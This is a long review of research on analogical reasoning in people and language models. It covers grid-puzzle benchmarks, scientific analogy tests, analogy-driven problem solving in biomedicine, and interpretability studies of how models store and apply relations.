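The coefficient is (955 × 133 − 13 × 382) / √(968 × 515 × 1,337 × 146). The numbers under the root are the row and column totals. Because many more answers had an accepted analogy than a correct grid, φ could not have exceeded about 0.45 even if every correct grid had come with an accepted analogy. Calling the link "moderate" therefore understates it. Of the answers with an accepted analogy, 71 per cent had a correct grid, compared with 9 per cent of those without.

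It is less clear that students thought of the analogy before they found the rule. Chen and colleagues accepted any description that captured the puzzle's core rule, so a student who worked out the rule by counting squares and then put it into everyday words would also pass. The grid and the description were on the same page, and students could complete them in either order. The 955 therefore includes everyone who found the rule and could describe it, however they found it.

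One author marked every answer, so we don't know whether another reader would have agreed. Chen and colleagues reply that they counted ambiguous cases as wrong and always report the strict score. This is a good answer for the grids, since an exact match needs no judgement, but the counts of accepted analogies still depend on that one author's judgement.

The students' scores also depend on whether they know the base. One puzzle represents a match-three game like Candy Crush, and the share of students who recognised it varied a lot, probably depending on whether they had played one. Chen and colleagues say that they mostly chose widely known things, and that their figures describe Chinese undergraduates and might not hold for other groups. They add that a person who fails because they never learned Kepler's law lacks knowledge of the base, which is different from being bad at analogy. That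 is fair, but a tester cannot tell from a wrong answer alone whether the person lacked the knowledge or the ability to draw the analogy.

### What the models scored

Chen and colleagues tested four models from late 2025. Each had to write out the answer grid as numbers, without running code. Two prompts gave the puzzle as text only. The other two added images and a key to the colours, and told the model that the rule might resemble something in real life. Each model answered each prompt three times, for twelve attempts per puzzle, and the main score counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right.

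| | Strict marking | Slips counted as right | Single answers right, strict marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one attempt | 58.35% | 68.96% | 58.35% |
| GPT 5.2 | 48.33% | 51.20% | 17.03% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.19% | 43.06% | 8.57% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.66% | 24.88% | 4.39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.18% | 8.61% | 1.71% |

The ten-point gap between people and GPT 5.2 in the first column greatly understates the difference in accuracy, because people had one attempt at each puzzle and GPT 5.2 had twelve. In the last column, where each answer counts separately, people were more than three times as accurate. GPT 5.2 was also inconsistent, answering correctly in only about four of twelve attempts on the puzzles it solved at least once.

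The models were also at a disadvantage in other ways. A model that wrote a grid of several hundred numbers could not look at the result, while students could see their drawing next to the question. Some outputs broke off in the middle or had mismatched brackets and were counted as wrong. The text-only prompts did not specify which colour each number stood for, so nothing in the melting puzzle suggested that the 6s were hot and the 1s cold.

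### Naming the analogy and solving the puzzle

The image prompts also asked each model to name the analogy. The contrast between models is clearest in the three pulley puzzles, in which things move by distances in a fixed ratio. Gemini named an accepted analogy for all three and solved two, while GPT 5.2 named none and solved none. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that difficulty finding the analogy limits how well models do on the whole test.

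The scores for all 200 puzzles point the other way, and three pulley puzzles are too few to outweigh them. Gemini named an accepted analogy for 183 puzzles and GPT 5.2 for 159, but GPT 5.2 solved many more than Gemini. Claude named one for 75 and solved about 15. Gemini and GPT 5.2 therefore named an accepted analogy for most of the puzzles they failed. Claude did not, but it still failed at least 60 puzzles for which it had named one.

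Some of those failures were drawing mistakes. Gemini's score rises by 14 points when these mistakes are counted as correct, and GPT 5.2's by only 3. In one puzzle about cups, Gemini moved the top thirteen rows of a stack one column to the right, splitting the picture in two. Chen and colleagues remark that people don't make this kind of mistake, because it is so easy to see. Other failures probably came from descriptions that were acceptable but too general. For example, a solver who knows only that something falls still doesn't know where it stops. Gemini mentioned gravity in 59 of its analogies, GPT 5.2 in 13, and the students in 7.

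Grok had the opposite pattern. It solved about 38 puzzles but named an accepted analogy for only 29, so it solved at least nine without giving one. It may have used analogies without stating them in the text-only prompts, which did not ask for them, but it could also have found the rules from the squares alone. In the melting puzzle, for example, a solver can notice without thinking of ice that the number of coloured squares stays the same and that they settle into level rows.

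Chen and colleagues concede that a solver can get the Kepler's law puzzle just by noticing that the purple area stays the same. They reply that the puzzles test whether a solver can carry real-world concepts over to a grid, and that physics is only one source of those concepts. But if a solver can reach the answer without the concept, a right answer doesn't prove that it carried anything over. The students very rarely gave right answers without an accepted analogy (13 of 968), though this is partly because the definition of an accepted analogy was generous.

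Another group of puzzles seems to depend mainly on visual perception. In the cat puzzle, the solver has to colour the eyes, ears and tail red, wherever they are and whichever way the cat faces. Students got 92 per cent of the animal puzzles right, while Gemini and GPT 5.2 each solved one of three. Solvers recognise the cat because its outline looks like a cat's, so in Gentner's terms the puzzle is closer to surface similarity than to far analogy. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) argues that ARC-style tests mix perception with reasoning, so low scores can make models seem worse at reasoning than they are.

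Perception was still a weak point a year later. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

### ConceptSIR

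Chen and colleagues also built a program, ConceptSIR, to help models with the puzzles. They took the idea from Copycat, in which one active concept can slip to a related one, as "next" becomes "previous" in the xyz problem. ConceptSIR divides the work between two models, Gemini 3 Pro for ideas and GPT 5.2 for code:

1. Gemini looks at the examples four times, attending to the colours, the shapes, the changes and the whole picture, and each time proposes something the puzzle might represent.
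2. It combines these proposals or moves to related ideas, and keeps the three most likely analogies.
3. GPT 5.2 writes a program for each analogy, and ConceptSIR runs the programs on the examples.
4. Where the output is wrong, the models revise the code, borrow parts from the best program so far, or change the analogy. They may also add a missing idea, such as that falling beads pile up.
5. When a program gets all the examples right, Gemini checks its answer to the question for anything odd.

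In the candle puzzle, the last step corrected a program that reproduced every example but deleted all the candles in the question. Gemini detected that they were missing, and the revised program correctly shortened each candle by a fixed number of squares.

A change of analogy helped GPT 5.2 solve the bead puzzle. On its own, GPT 5.2 described the puzzle as moving plants into planter boxes and solved it once in twelve attempts. Given Gemini's description of beads sliding down strings, it wrote two correct programs within three rounds of revision.

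Chen and colleagues tried ConceptSIR on 17 puzzles, most of which had been very hard for the four models, with a limit of five rounds. It solved 9 (53 per cent), while GPT 5.2 alone had solved 7 (41 per cent) in its twelve attempts. ConceptSIR solved those seven plus the candles puzzle and one about refraction that no model had solved, which is a small gain from a single run.

It is also unclear which part of the program produced the gain. ConceptSIR could run code and compare the result with the examples, while the models in the main test could do neither. Entries in the previous year's ARC competition had already improved a lot through this kind of checking, without searching for analogies. Chen and colleagues think more rounds would solve more puzzles, but they note that code is a poor way to express some rules, especially those about animal shapes.

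### Newer models and higher effort

Chen and colleagues conclude that "far analogical reasoning remains an open problem for contemporary LLMs". The four models they tested were about a year old by December 2026, and nobody appears to have published scores for newer ones on these puzzles. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose sharply over the same year, but its puzzles don't represent everyday things, so the rise does not show that current models would recognise a pulley. However, many of the errors on Chen and colleagues' puzzles came from failing to track squares or draw grids accurately, and a model that solves nine in ten ARC-AGI-2 puzzles must be good at both.

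The models might also have done better with different settings. Chen and colleagues left each model's reasoning effort at its default, and they describe their scores as what the models achieved within the study's budget, with no claim that this was their limit. On other grid puzzles, effort has made a large difference. *Continual-ARC* (2026) reports one-attempt scores on 50 unpublished rules:

| Model and reasoning effort | Correct |
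|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, low | 26.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium | 55.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna, high | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 98.5% |

Default settings may explain Claude Opus 4.5's very low score. It used about 169,000 tokens per puzzle across all its attempts, less than a third of GPT 5.2's 571,000, so it probably reasoned much less. A general weakness at grid puzzles is a less likely explanation. *PotARCin* (2026) tested three newer models, set to low effort, on a group of grid tasks called P-ARC. Claude Opus 4.6 got 64 per cent of the output grids right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 45 per cent and GPT-5.4 31 per cent, the reverse of the order in Chen and colleagues' results. But longer reasoning alone is not enough, since Grok used 2.46 million tokens per puzzle and still solved fewer than GPT 5.2 or Gemini.

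The study is therefore good evidence that four models from late 2025 did much worse than students on these puzzles at default settings, and weak evidence about the best models a year later. Chen and colleagues have published all the puzzles and their code, so the test would be easy to rerun. But the results would be harder to interpret the longer people wait, since models trained after publication may have seen the answers.

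## Producing distant analogies in science

In the grid puzzles about melting ice and pulleys, the solver had to think of the familiar process unaided, but the puzzle designers had made sure there was one to find. A scientist with an unsolved problem has no guarantee that a useful analogy exists. They have to find another field where things work in a similar way, decide which parts correspond, and take from it an idea that holds up in their own field. Researchers first tested whether models could match the corresponding parts, because a test-writer can prepare an answer key for that.

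### Matching the parts of two systems

*Scientific and Creative Analogies in Pretrained Language Models* (Czinczoll, Yannakoudakis and colleagues, 2022) tests models on scientific analogies and metaphors that link distant fields, such as the analogy between the atom and the solar system. A model had to map a whole set of concepts from one field to the other. The language models of the time did badly, and a high score on a large set of ordinary word analogies did not predict success on this task.

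*Beneath Surface Similarity* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces a similar test called SCAR. Five undergraduates from different subjects compiled its 400 analogies, which span 13 fields and have about four pairs of concepts each. In one, the model is given a camera as System A, an eye as System B, and a scrambled list of each system's parts. It has to pair film with retina, diaphragm with iris, aperture with pupil, lens with lens, and black paint with choroid, the dark layer behind the retina. An analogy counts as correct only if every pair is right.

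| | Pairs right | Whole analogies right |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4, with a solved example and background text | 77.2% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4 | 73.3% | 58.5% |
| ChatGPT | 66.5% | 46.6% |

Random pairing would get one pair right per analogy on average, or about 25 per cent. The human scores are the average of two graduate students. They missed 16.6 per cent of the analogies and 14.1 per cent of the pairs, so when they got an analogy wrong, they got most of its pairs wrong. They seem more likely to have not known the subject than to have confused two parts of it. GPT-4 more often got some of the pairs right and mixed up the others.

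SCAR is easier than its subject matter suggests. Many of its analogies stay within one field, and the students worked from analogies the researchers had found online, which may also have been in GPT-4's training data. Some pairs, such as lens with lens, can be matched without understanding how the systems work. Yuan and colleagues also tried pairing the concepts using only the similarity of their word vectors, and this worked better when an algorithm forced the pairs to be one-to-one.

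In a harder version, the models received a description of each system but no lists, so they had to choose the concepts as well as match them. They found relatively few of the pairs in the answer key. Because the key might omit sensible pairs, two readers also judged the pairs that the models proposed for 50 of the analogies, and the models did better by that measure. Open answers are generally hard to score because someone has to judge each one.

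### Scientific processes with the events reordered

Sultan, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *ParallelPARC*, used a model to write the analogies for their test, so the work also shows how well a model of that period could produce them. When they simply asked GPT-3.5 for two analogous scientific processes, it repeated itself and kept choosing closely related topics. It often found no analogy when they asked for one in a narrow field such as zoology.

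They had more success with a more guided method. They took 390 titles of short texts about scientific processes and asked GPT-3.5 for a similar process in each of four broad fields: engineering, natural science, social science, and biomedicine and health. The model first had to list the relations the two processes shared, and a separate prompt turned the list into a paragraph. One result compares a solar panel with photosynthesis. Sunlight powers an electric current in the panel and chemical reactions in the plant, and the panel's cells and the plant's chloroplasts both convert energy.

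Even with this method, crowdworkers accepted fewer than 30 per cent of the analogies in a sample. Their most common objection was that the listed relations did not really match. In the StoryAnalogy study, people had accepted about 76 per cent of GPT-3.5's two-sentence analogies, but Sultan and colleagues set a higher standard, under which workers could reject an analogy for one wrong relation.

The final test has 310 analogies that three workers all accepted. By majority vote, 40 per cent are far analogies and the rest are near. Workers disagreed more often about far ones.

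GPT-4 then wrote a misleading version of each correct paragraph by swapping two events, one of which depended on the other. For example, a paragraph about bats finding prey by echo is correctly paired with one about submarines using sonar. The submarine sends out sound, the sound bounces off an object, and the crew interprets the echo. In the misleading version, the crew interprets the echo before the submarine sends out any sound. The individual relations are the same, but the causes no longer fit together, as in the wrong version of Gentner's story about Zerdia.

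In the main task, the solver reads two paragraphs and decides whether the processes they describe are analogous. Half the pairs are true analogies, a quarter are random, and a quarter use the misleading version.

| | Overall | True analogies | Random pairs | Misleading versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, no training | 79% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| People, after seeing examples of their errors | 92.5% | 95% | 100% | 80% |
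| GPT-4, no examples | 79.5% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4, after five examples of its errors | 78% | 86.5% | 98.1% | 40.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 73.9% | 79.7% | 100% | 36.1% |
| ChatGPT | 68.2% | 53.5% | 96.8% | 69.0% |

Untrained people and GPT-4 had nearly the same overall score, but people rejected many good analogies, while GPT-4 accepted about two thirds of the misleading ones. The 13-point human lead that Sultan and colleagues report appears only after training, which helped people but not GPT-4. The trained group answered only 40 questions, ten of them with misleading versions, so their 80 per cent on those is eight out of ten.

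A misleading paragraph also describes the steps of sonar in an impossible order, so a careful reader could reject it without comparing it with the bats. A model that knows how sonar works might overlook the error. GPT-4's low score therefore shows that it did not check the order of events, but not whether it would miss a broken causal link in a paragraph that made sense.

GPT-4 did better when it could compare paragraphs side by side. In a four-way choice, it got 95.5 per cent right when the wrong options were random paragraphs and 83.2 per cent when they included misleading versions. Trained people got 100 and 96 per cent. These models date from 2023, like those in the SCAR study, so neither set of scores is strong evidence of how current models perform.

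### Solving research problems by analogy

By 2026, researchers were asking models to find the distant field themselves. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, gave three models from late 2025 open research problems in biomedicine. Their method uses two prompts:

1. **Extraction.** The model lists the objects in the problem, what each one does, and how they are related. It then proposes a similar problem in another field, pairs up the objects, and states which relations carry over.
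2. **Search.** The model receives the problem and the analogy, and looks for an existing method in the other field that deals with the shared relations.

For a drug delivery problem, the model compared an implant that releases a cancer drug to a leaking underground storage tank. The drug corresponds to the contaminant and the healthy tissue to the water supply. In both cases, a fixed source releases a substance that spreads through an uneven material, becomes less concentrated with distance, and gradually drains away. The search then found software that predicts how pollution spreads through groundwater.

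Shen and colleagues compared this with two simpler requests. One only asked for solutions. The other asked the model to name other fields and then find a solution in one of them, without spelling out an analogy. The 50 problems came from published papers that had used an analogy with another field, and a model rewrote each problem to remove hints about that field. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash produced the analogies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored them from 0 to 10, and the table averages its scores over the three models.

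| | Just asked for solutions | Asked for solutions from other fields | Two-step analogy | Analogy in the published paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between fields | 2.9 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Structural depth | 7.3 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Novelty | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Usefulness for the problem | 8.5 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 7.4 |

Shen and colleagues say the two-step analogies were more than three times as distant as those from the plain request. That is true for Claude, whose score rose from 2.29 to 6.99, but the other two models' scores slightly more than doubled. Much of the increase came from asking for another field, since scores already reached 5.7 when the request did so without an analogy. Structural depth hardly changed, and the judge rated the two-step analogies less useful than those from either simpler request.

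The depth score is also difficult to trust. The judge's instructions defined it as how "well-defined and meaningful" the pairs of objects were. This definition omits the layers of connected relations that make an analogy deep in Gentner's theory, so a clear list of pairs could score highly without any causal relations. To check the judge, four researchers in biomedical AI compared its high-scoring analogies with its low-scoring ones.

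| Judge's score | Votes that agreed with the judge | Agreement between people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 88.6% | 0.451 |
| Novelty | 75.7% | 0.327 |
| Structural depth | 60.0% | −0.133 |

On depth, 21 of the people's 35 votes, excluding ties, agreed with the judge, which could easily happen by chance. The negative kappa means that people agreed with one another less often than if they had voted at random. Their instructions said that a quick scan was often enough. That may be enough to judge whether economics is far from cell biology, but it is a poor way to judge whether a system of relations holds together. The study therefore provides good evidence that the method finds more distant fields, but almost none about whether its analogies are deeper.

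### Whether the solutions were better

The two-step method produced more varied solutions. When Shen and colleagues pooled 150 solutions per problem, it produced the equivalent of about 16 distinct ones, compared with 8 for the request for other fields and 6 for the plain request. The judge also found no earlier use of the proposed method on that kind of problem for 50 to 69 per cent of the two-step solutions, depending on the model, compared with less than 10 per cent for the plain request.

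People agreed that the two-step solutions were more novel, choosing them over solutions from the request for other fields 78 per cent of the time. But they called only 67 per cent of the two-step solutions reasonable, compared with 86 per cent of the others.

To find out whether any of the ideas worked, Shen and colleagues picked four problems, chose one promising solution for each, and had a coding agent build it.

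| Problem | Analogy | Method brought over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how individual cells respond to a drug | Consumers who react differently to the same economic policy | Models that treat a population as a mix of subgroups | Combined with an existing model, cut the error in the spread of responses from 1.65 to 0.13, with similar accuracy on the average response |
| Finding which signals between cells have an effect | A radio receiver picking out a broadcast from noise | Signal-to-noise ratio | Beat 14 published methods on one of two measures |
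| Measuring how one side of a mouse's brain influences the other | Traffic between communication networks | A statistical method that allows for each system's own past | About as good as the existing method |
| Predicting the effects of short synthetic strands of genetic material | Chess pieces, whose value depends on their square | Tables of values by position | Beat a simple baseline in 11 of 12 comparisons; an extended version beat or tied the best published result in 4 of 12 |

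These are gains on real data, which most tests of analogy can't show. But nobody built the solutions proposed in response to the simpler requests for the same four problems, so the gains may not be due to the analogies. Mixture models and signal-to-noise ratios are standard statistical tools, and a model might have suggested them without an analogy to consumers or radios. The chess example is the most convincing of the four, because its solution blends one table of values for the ends of the strand with another for the middle, an idea taken from the way chess programs blend tables for the opening and the endgame.

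For these four problems, unlike in the main experiment, Shen and colleagues used a search tool that looks up its sources, because the other models had sometimes invented papers and code. They also chose the solutions by hand, so the four successes don't show how often a typical proposal would work.

### The same prompt for people and models

Drawing on a distant field may help people and models differently. Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) tested this with product design in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*. They asked 140 people and seven models, the newest from 2025, to invent features for ten products, such as a backpack or a car. Some had to borrow a property from a randomly chosen source, such as a cactus, a tornado or a symphony orchestra. The others started from something the product's users needed. A model then rewrote all 2,800 ideas in the same style,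 and about 1,000 people rated them from 1 to 5.

The random source raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93. The models' ideas were more original than people's under both prompts, but the random source did not make them more original overall. The statistical estimates imply that their average originality fell by about 0.12.

The effect depended on how far the source was from the product. More distant pairs produced more original ideas from people and models alike. People gained even with fairly close sources, while the two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, gained only with distant ones:

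| Pairs included | Gain in originality for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|
| All | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Most distant half | 0.12 |
| Most distant tenth | 0.24 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get no source tend to stay close to the product they are improving, so almost any outside idea takes them somewhere new. A model trained on thousands of lifetimes' worth of text may already reach distant ideas without help. As they point out, though, this explanation on its own predicts that the best models would gain least from a distant source, and those were the models that gained. Those models may be better at using a distant idea once they have it.

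People and models also borrowed different features from the source. Given a pickle and a car, many people proposed green, bumpy paint, while the models proposed a coating with tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches. Given a cactus and a backpack, people added thorns to deter thieves, and models proposed fine spines that collect water from the air. One of the researchers scored all 1,400 such ideas from 1 (copying an appearance) to 5 (copying a mechanism). Human ideas mostly scored near the bottom and model ideas near the top.

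This is the reverse of the story tests, in which older models were misled by surface similarities and people mostly were not. The product designers could use any likeness they wanted, though, so copying an appearance was a legitimate answer. People may have copied appearances because they made little effort, but when Liu and colleagues told several models to answer like a lazy person, the ideas got shorter and still mostly copied mechanisms. Telling the models to answer like an artist interested in appearances did produce pickle-green cars. Liu and colleagues think people know pickles mainly by sight and taste, while models know them mainly from text about how things work.

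### Scoring an analogy that has no answer key

Raters in the product study tended to find more original ideas less feasible (a correlation of −0.74). One person proposed a pickle-inspired desk that smelled of vinegar and leaked juice when squeezed, which scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness. The models' ideas were more sensible but may also be infeasible, because raters judged how plausible a short description sounded, and nobody checked whether, for example, capsules of brine would protect a car's paint.

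Distant analogies are easy to produce but hard to check. Two things chosen at random are likely to be far apart, so a distance score rates "coffee is like the solar system" as highly as a real discovery. Novelty scores have the same weakness. The judge in Shen and colleagues' study looked for earlier uses of a method on the same kind of problem, but a method that makes no sense for that problem also has no earlier uses. Judging soundness requires someone who knows both fields to check the relations one at a time, and few people know both seismology and neuroscience.

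Language models know something about almost every field, which makes them attractive as judges. Zhang and Lyu, in *Can Language Models Serve as Analogy Annotators?*, proposed a staged prompt, based on structure-mapping theory, for sorting pairs of stories into six types. The evidence from the science tests is mixed. When GPT-4 labelled a candidate pair in the *ParallelPARC* project as a likely analogy, the majority of the workers agreed 79.5 per cent of the time. But it also accepted most of the paragraphs whose events were in the wrong order. A judge that misses such errors would give high marks to an analogy with the right parts but the wrong causes. Newer models may be better at this, but the disagreement over depth in 2026 shows that people could not supply a reliable standard to check them against.

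A sounder test would ignore how the analogy looks and check what follows from it. For example, an experiment can check the Structure-Mapping Engine's inference that a difference in temperature causes heat to flow. The same approach could work for models:

- The solver gets a problem whose answer the tester knows but the solver cannot have read.
- It proposes an analogy and states a prediction that follows from it.
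- The tester checks the prediction against the facts.
- Other solvers make predictions without an analogy, or with a deliberately poor one, to show whether the good analogy made the difference.

No study appears to have done all of this. Shen and colleagues came closest by building four solutions and measuring the results, but they left out the comparison. In *Boosting Scientific Concepts Understanding*, Yuan, Jiayang and colleagues tested a different use of analogies, measuring whether those written by a "teacher" model help a "student" model understand scientific concepts. This measures whether an analogy explains something already known, not whether it leads to anything new. An explanation can also help by restating the facts, regardless of the analogy it contains.

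Shen and colleagues have published a collection of 266 biomedical papers built on analogies with other fields, which provides part of the material for a better test. A tester could take any papers of this kind published after a model's training ended, describe each problem to the model, ask for an analogy and a prediction, and compare the prediction with what the scientists found.

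## Which step of analogy-making fails

Even a test that checked an analogy's predictions against the facts would show only that a model had gone wrong, not where. The model may have misread one of the situations, missed the relation that mattered, paired the wrong parts, or found the right analogy and failed to use it. To locate the failure, researchers split analogy-making into steps. The table shows one such split for a word analogy and for the ARN question about Johnny, the overworked employee.

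| Step | "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to ____" | Johnny's story |
|---|---|---|
| Take in the situations | Two novels and a writer | Johnny has too much work, keeps going and gets the offer of a raise |
| Extract the relations | Jane Austen wrote *Persuasion* | His effort leads to the offer |
| Restate them abstractly | A book and its author | Hardship ends in reward |
| Align the two | *1984* takes the place of *Persuasion* | The workload goes with the woman's breakup, and the raise with her anniversary |
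| Apply the result | George Orwell | Choose the woman's story |

*Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* describes a similar set of processes and says that they overlap, depend on one another and need not run in order. A reader may realize only after reading the woman's story that Johnny's is about hardship and reward. An error that appears at one step may therefore have started at another.

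Scores alone give a few hints about which step fails. Gemini 3 Pro named an accepted analogy for 183 of the 200 grid puzzles based on everyday things but solved fewer than a third of them, so many of its failures came after it had recognised the analogy. For better evidence, researchers have looked inside models or given one of the steps to another program.

### Storing a relation and applying it

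Activations are the numbers a language model computes for each token at each layer. The model updates them at each layer using the activations of earlier tokens. Anyone with a copy of the model can read these numbers, block the flow of information between two tokens, or overwrite one set of activations with another.

*The Curious Case of Analogies* used all three techniques on questions like the one about Jane Austen. The researchers first removed questions that a model could fail for lack of knowledge. They kept the question above only if the model could complete both "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is". They also removed questions that a model could answer without the first pair, for example because "1984 is to" was enough to produce George Orwell. Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 14B answered 47, 43 and 57 per cent of the remaining questions correctly. The second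 filter lowered these figures because it removed only questions that the models could answer, but the models still failed on many analogies whose facts they knew.

The researchers then compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each model. The answers often changed when they blocked the end of the question from drawing on "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference, so by then "Jane Austen" must have carried most of what the model needed from the first pair. In the wrong answers, the word "as", which links the two pairs, also had a strong influence.

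To see what the activations contained, the researchers copied them into a new prompt and had the model describe them. The prompt gave examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ended with "Persuasion is to x", where the activations for "Jane Austen" replaced those for x. If the model continued with "author of", the researchers counted the relation as present. The relation was present much less often when the model had answered wrongly than when it had answered correctly, while facts about the individual items were present about equally often in both cases.

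One weakness of this way of reading activations is that the prompt used to check "1984" already contained the answer, "x is to George Orwell", so the model could have inferred the relation while describing it. But that does not explain the gap between right and wrong answers, since the models had the facts in both cases.

The researchers tried two repairs to test whether extracting the relation was the only problem. In questions the model had answered wrongly about three relations (author, composer and official language), they replaced the first pair with one that had worked in another question about the same relation. If the model still failed, they copied the activations of the second item, the equivalent of "Jane Austen", onto the word "as".

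| | Llama 2 13B | Gemma 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures repaired by a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| Remaining failures repaired by copying onto "as" | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| All failures repaired by one or the other | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

When a new first pair corrected the answer, the model could apply the relation but had not found it in the original pair. When copying activations corrected the answer, the information was already in the model but had not reached the place where it was needed. The researchers conclude that models have difficulty applying a relation, separate from finding it, whereas people mainly struggle to find the relation and can usually apply it once they have it.

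The split between the two causes is approximate. Some first pairs may simply be clearer examples of a relation than others. Washington and Ottawa, for instance, are more obviously examples of capitals than London, which is known for other things too. For the second repair, the researchers tried every combination of layers and reported the best one, so 38.1 per cent is the most that copying achieved, and a combination chosen in advance would probably have done worse. Neither repair fixed the remaining 38 to 50 per cent of failures, and the experiment does not show which step went wrong in those cases. The relations were also single facts that a model could look up, without the connected structure that makes an analogy deep.

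### Alignment between two stories

The same study looked for signs of alignment in story analogies. It used the 360 multiple-choice questions from StoryAnalogy but kept only the right answer and the look-alike as options. Each model answered every question twice, once with the options in each order, and got credit only if it was right both times. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Llama 2 13B scored 42 per cent, Qwen2.5 14B 55 per cent and Gemma 2 9B 61 per cent.

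The researchers measured alignment by comparing token activations. For each token in the first story, they found the most similar token in the second, then checked whether the match was mutual, meaning it also held in the other direction. The similarities below are invented, but the researchers did find mutual matches between water and air and between house and lungs in one pair of stories.

| | air | lungs | fills |
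|---|---|---|---|
| **water** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **house** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **floods** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

"Water" and "air" are each other's best match, as are "house" and "lungs". The best match for "floods" is "air", but "air" is closer to "water", so that match does not count. The alignment score is the number of mutual matches divided by the length of the shorter story, so the score here is 2/3.

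When the models answered correctly, the first story aligned better with the right answer than with the look-alike, most clearly in the middle layers. When they answered wrongly, the look-alike aligned better in most layers. This difference is notable because the look-alike shares more nouns with the first story, which should have raised its score in both cases.

The score may partly reflect grammar, though. Khojasteh and colleagues point out that the right answers in StoryAnalogy often copy the sentence structure of the first story. One story begins "The judge made a sentence for the crime" and its analogue "The doctor made a diagnosis of the disease." Tokens in the same position in these sentences could match even if the model doesn't grasp what judges and doctors have in common. The researchers also did not alter the alignment to see whether the answers changed, so the alignment could result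 from recognising the analogy rather than cause the model to recognise it.

They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the activations whether a pair of stories was a true analogy or a look-alike. Its accuracy averaged 82.9 per cent across Qwen's layers 20 to 30, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But a probe that detected only shared nouns could also do well, by choosing the pair with fewer of them. Even a probe that detects the analogy shows only that the activations contain the information. McGovern and colleagues' probe found parallel phrases in Latin far better than the model's own answers did, but they cite a warning that models do not necessarily use information that a probe can detect.

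### Attention heads that work with variables

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced a whole analogy through a model, from the examples to the answer. In their very simple task, each example had three tokens, with the third repeating either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). After two examples, the model had to complete a third. The tokens were random fragments of words, so the model could not rely on familiar associations. Llama 3.1 70B was right 95 per cent of the time.

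The model has about 5,000 attention heads, the units that decide which earlier tokens to draw on and what to take from them. Yang and colleagues found three kinds that together solve the task:

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within each example and replace them with a variable, a marker of the token's role (A or B).
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads look at the variables that ended the earlier examples and predict which comes next.
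3. In the late layers, retrieval heads find the token that fills the predicted role in the unfinished example, and the model outputs it.

The main evidence came from copying activations between prompts like these two:

| | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 (ABA) | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| Prompt 2 (ABB) | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

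The answer to both prompts is "ks", which is the first token in prompt 1 and the second in prompt 2. If a head in prompt 2 carries the literal token "ks", copying its output into prompt 1 should change nothing. If it carries the instruction to repeat the second token, the answer to prompt 1 should shift to "ixe". Copying from certain heads in the early and middle layers produced this shift. To find the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues kept the rule the same and swapped the two tokens in the unfinished example. Copying from heads in the late layers then changed the literal token.

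The heads were also necessary. As the researchers switched off the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to switch off almost all of them to get the same effect.

The variables were not perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contained some information about the particular tokens. Even so, a decoder trained on one set of tokens identified the rule from a completely different set more than 98 per cent of the time.

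Yang and colleagues tested 13 models and found all three kinds of head in the nine newer ones, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which were nearly perfect at the task with ten examples. They found only weak evidence for these heads in the older GPT-2 models, which did badly at the task. The same three stages also appeared in simple letter strings and in word analogies based on synonyms and opposites. The heads used for the ABA task overlapped with those used for letter strings, but much less with those used for word analogies, so the models seem to repeat the same method without always using the same heads.

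These experiments explain more about how models succeed than why they fail. In the first version of the study, Yang and colleagues copied activations for 20 randomly chosen prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. The rules are also very simple, because the only relation involved is that two tokens are the same. Psychologists have tested whether seven-month-old infants can learn such patterns. The last step, applying the relation, is easier too, because the answer is already in the prompt. To finish the analogy about Jane Austen, a model must recall George Orwell, which may be why applying the relation was harder there.

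Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied cases in which models fail on such rules because they have seen too few examples. In three model families, the three-stage process was detectable well before the models became accurate. Accuracy with one example rose from 17 to 88 per cent when Wessel copied in activations from prompts with a different number of examples. The models could evidently apply the rule but had not identified it firmly enough from a single example. Adding a ready-made summary of the task, called a function vector, to prompts with no examples raised accuracy to as much as 86 per cent, but only if the retrieval stage was intact.

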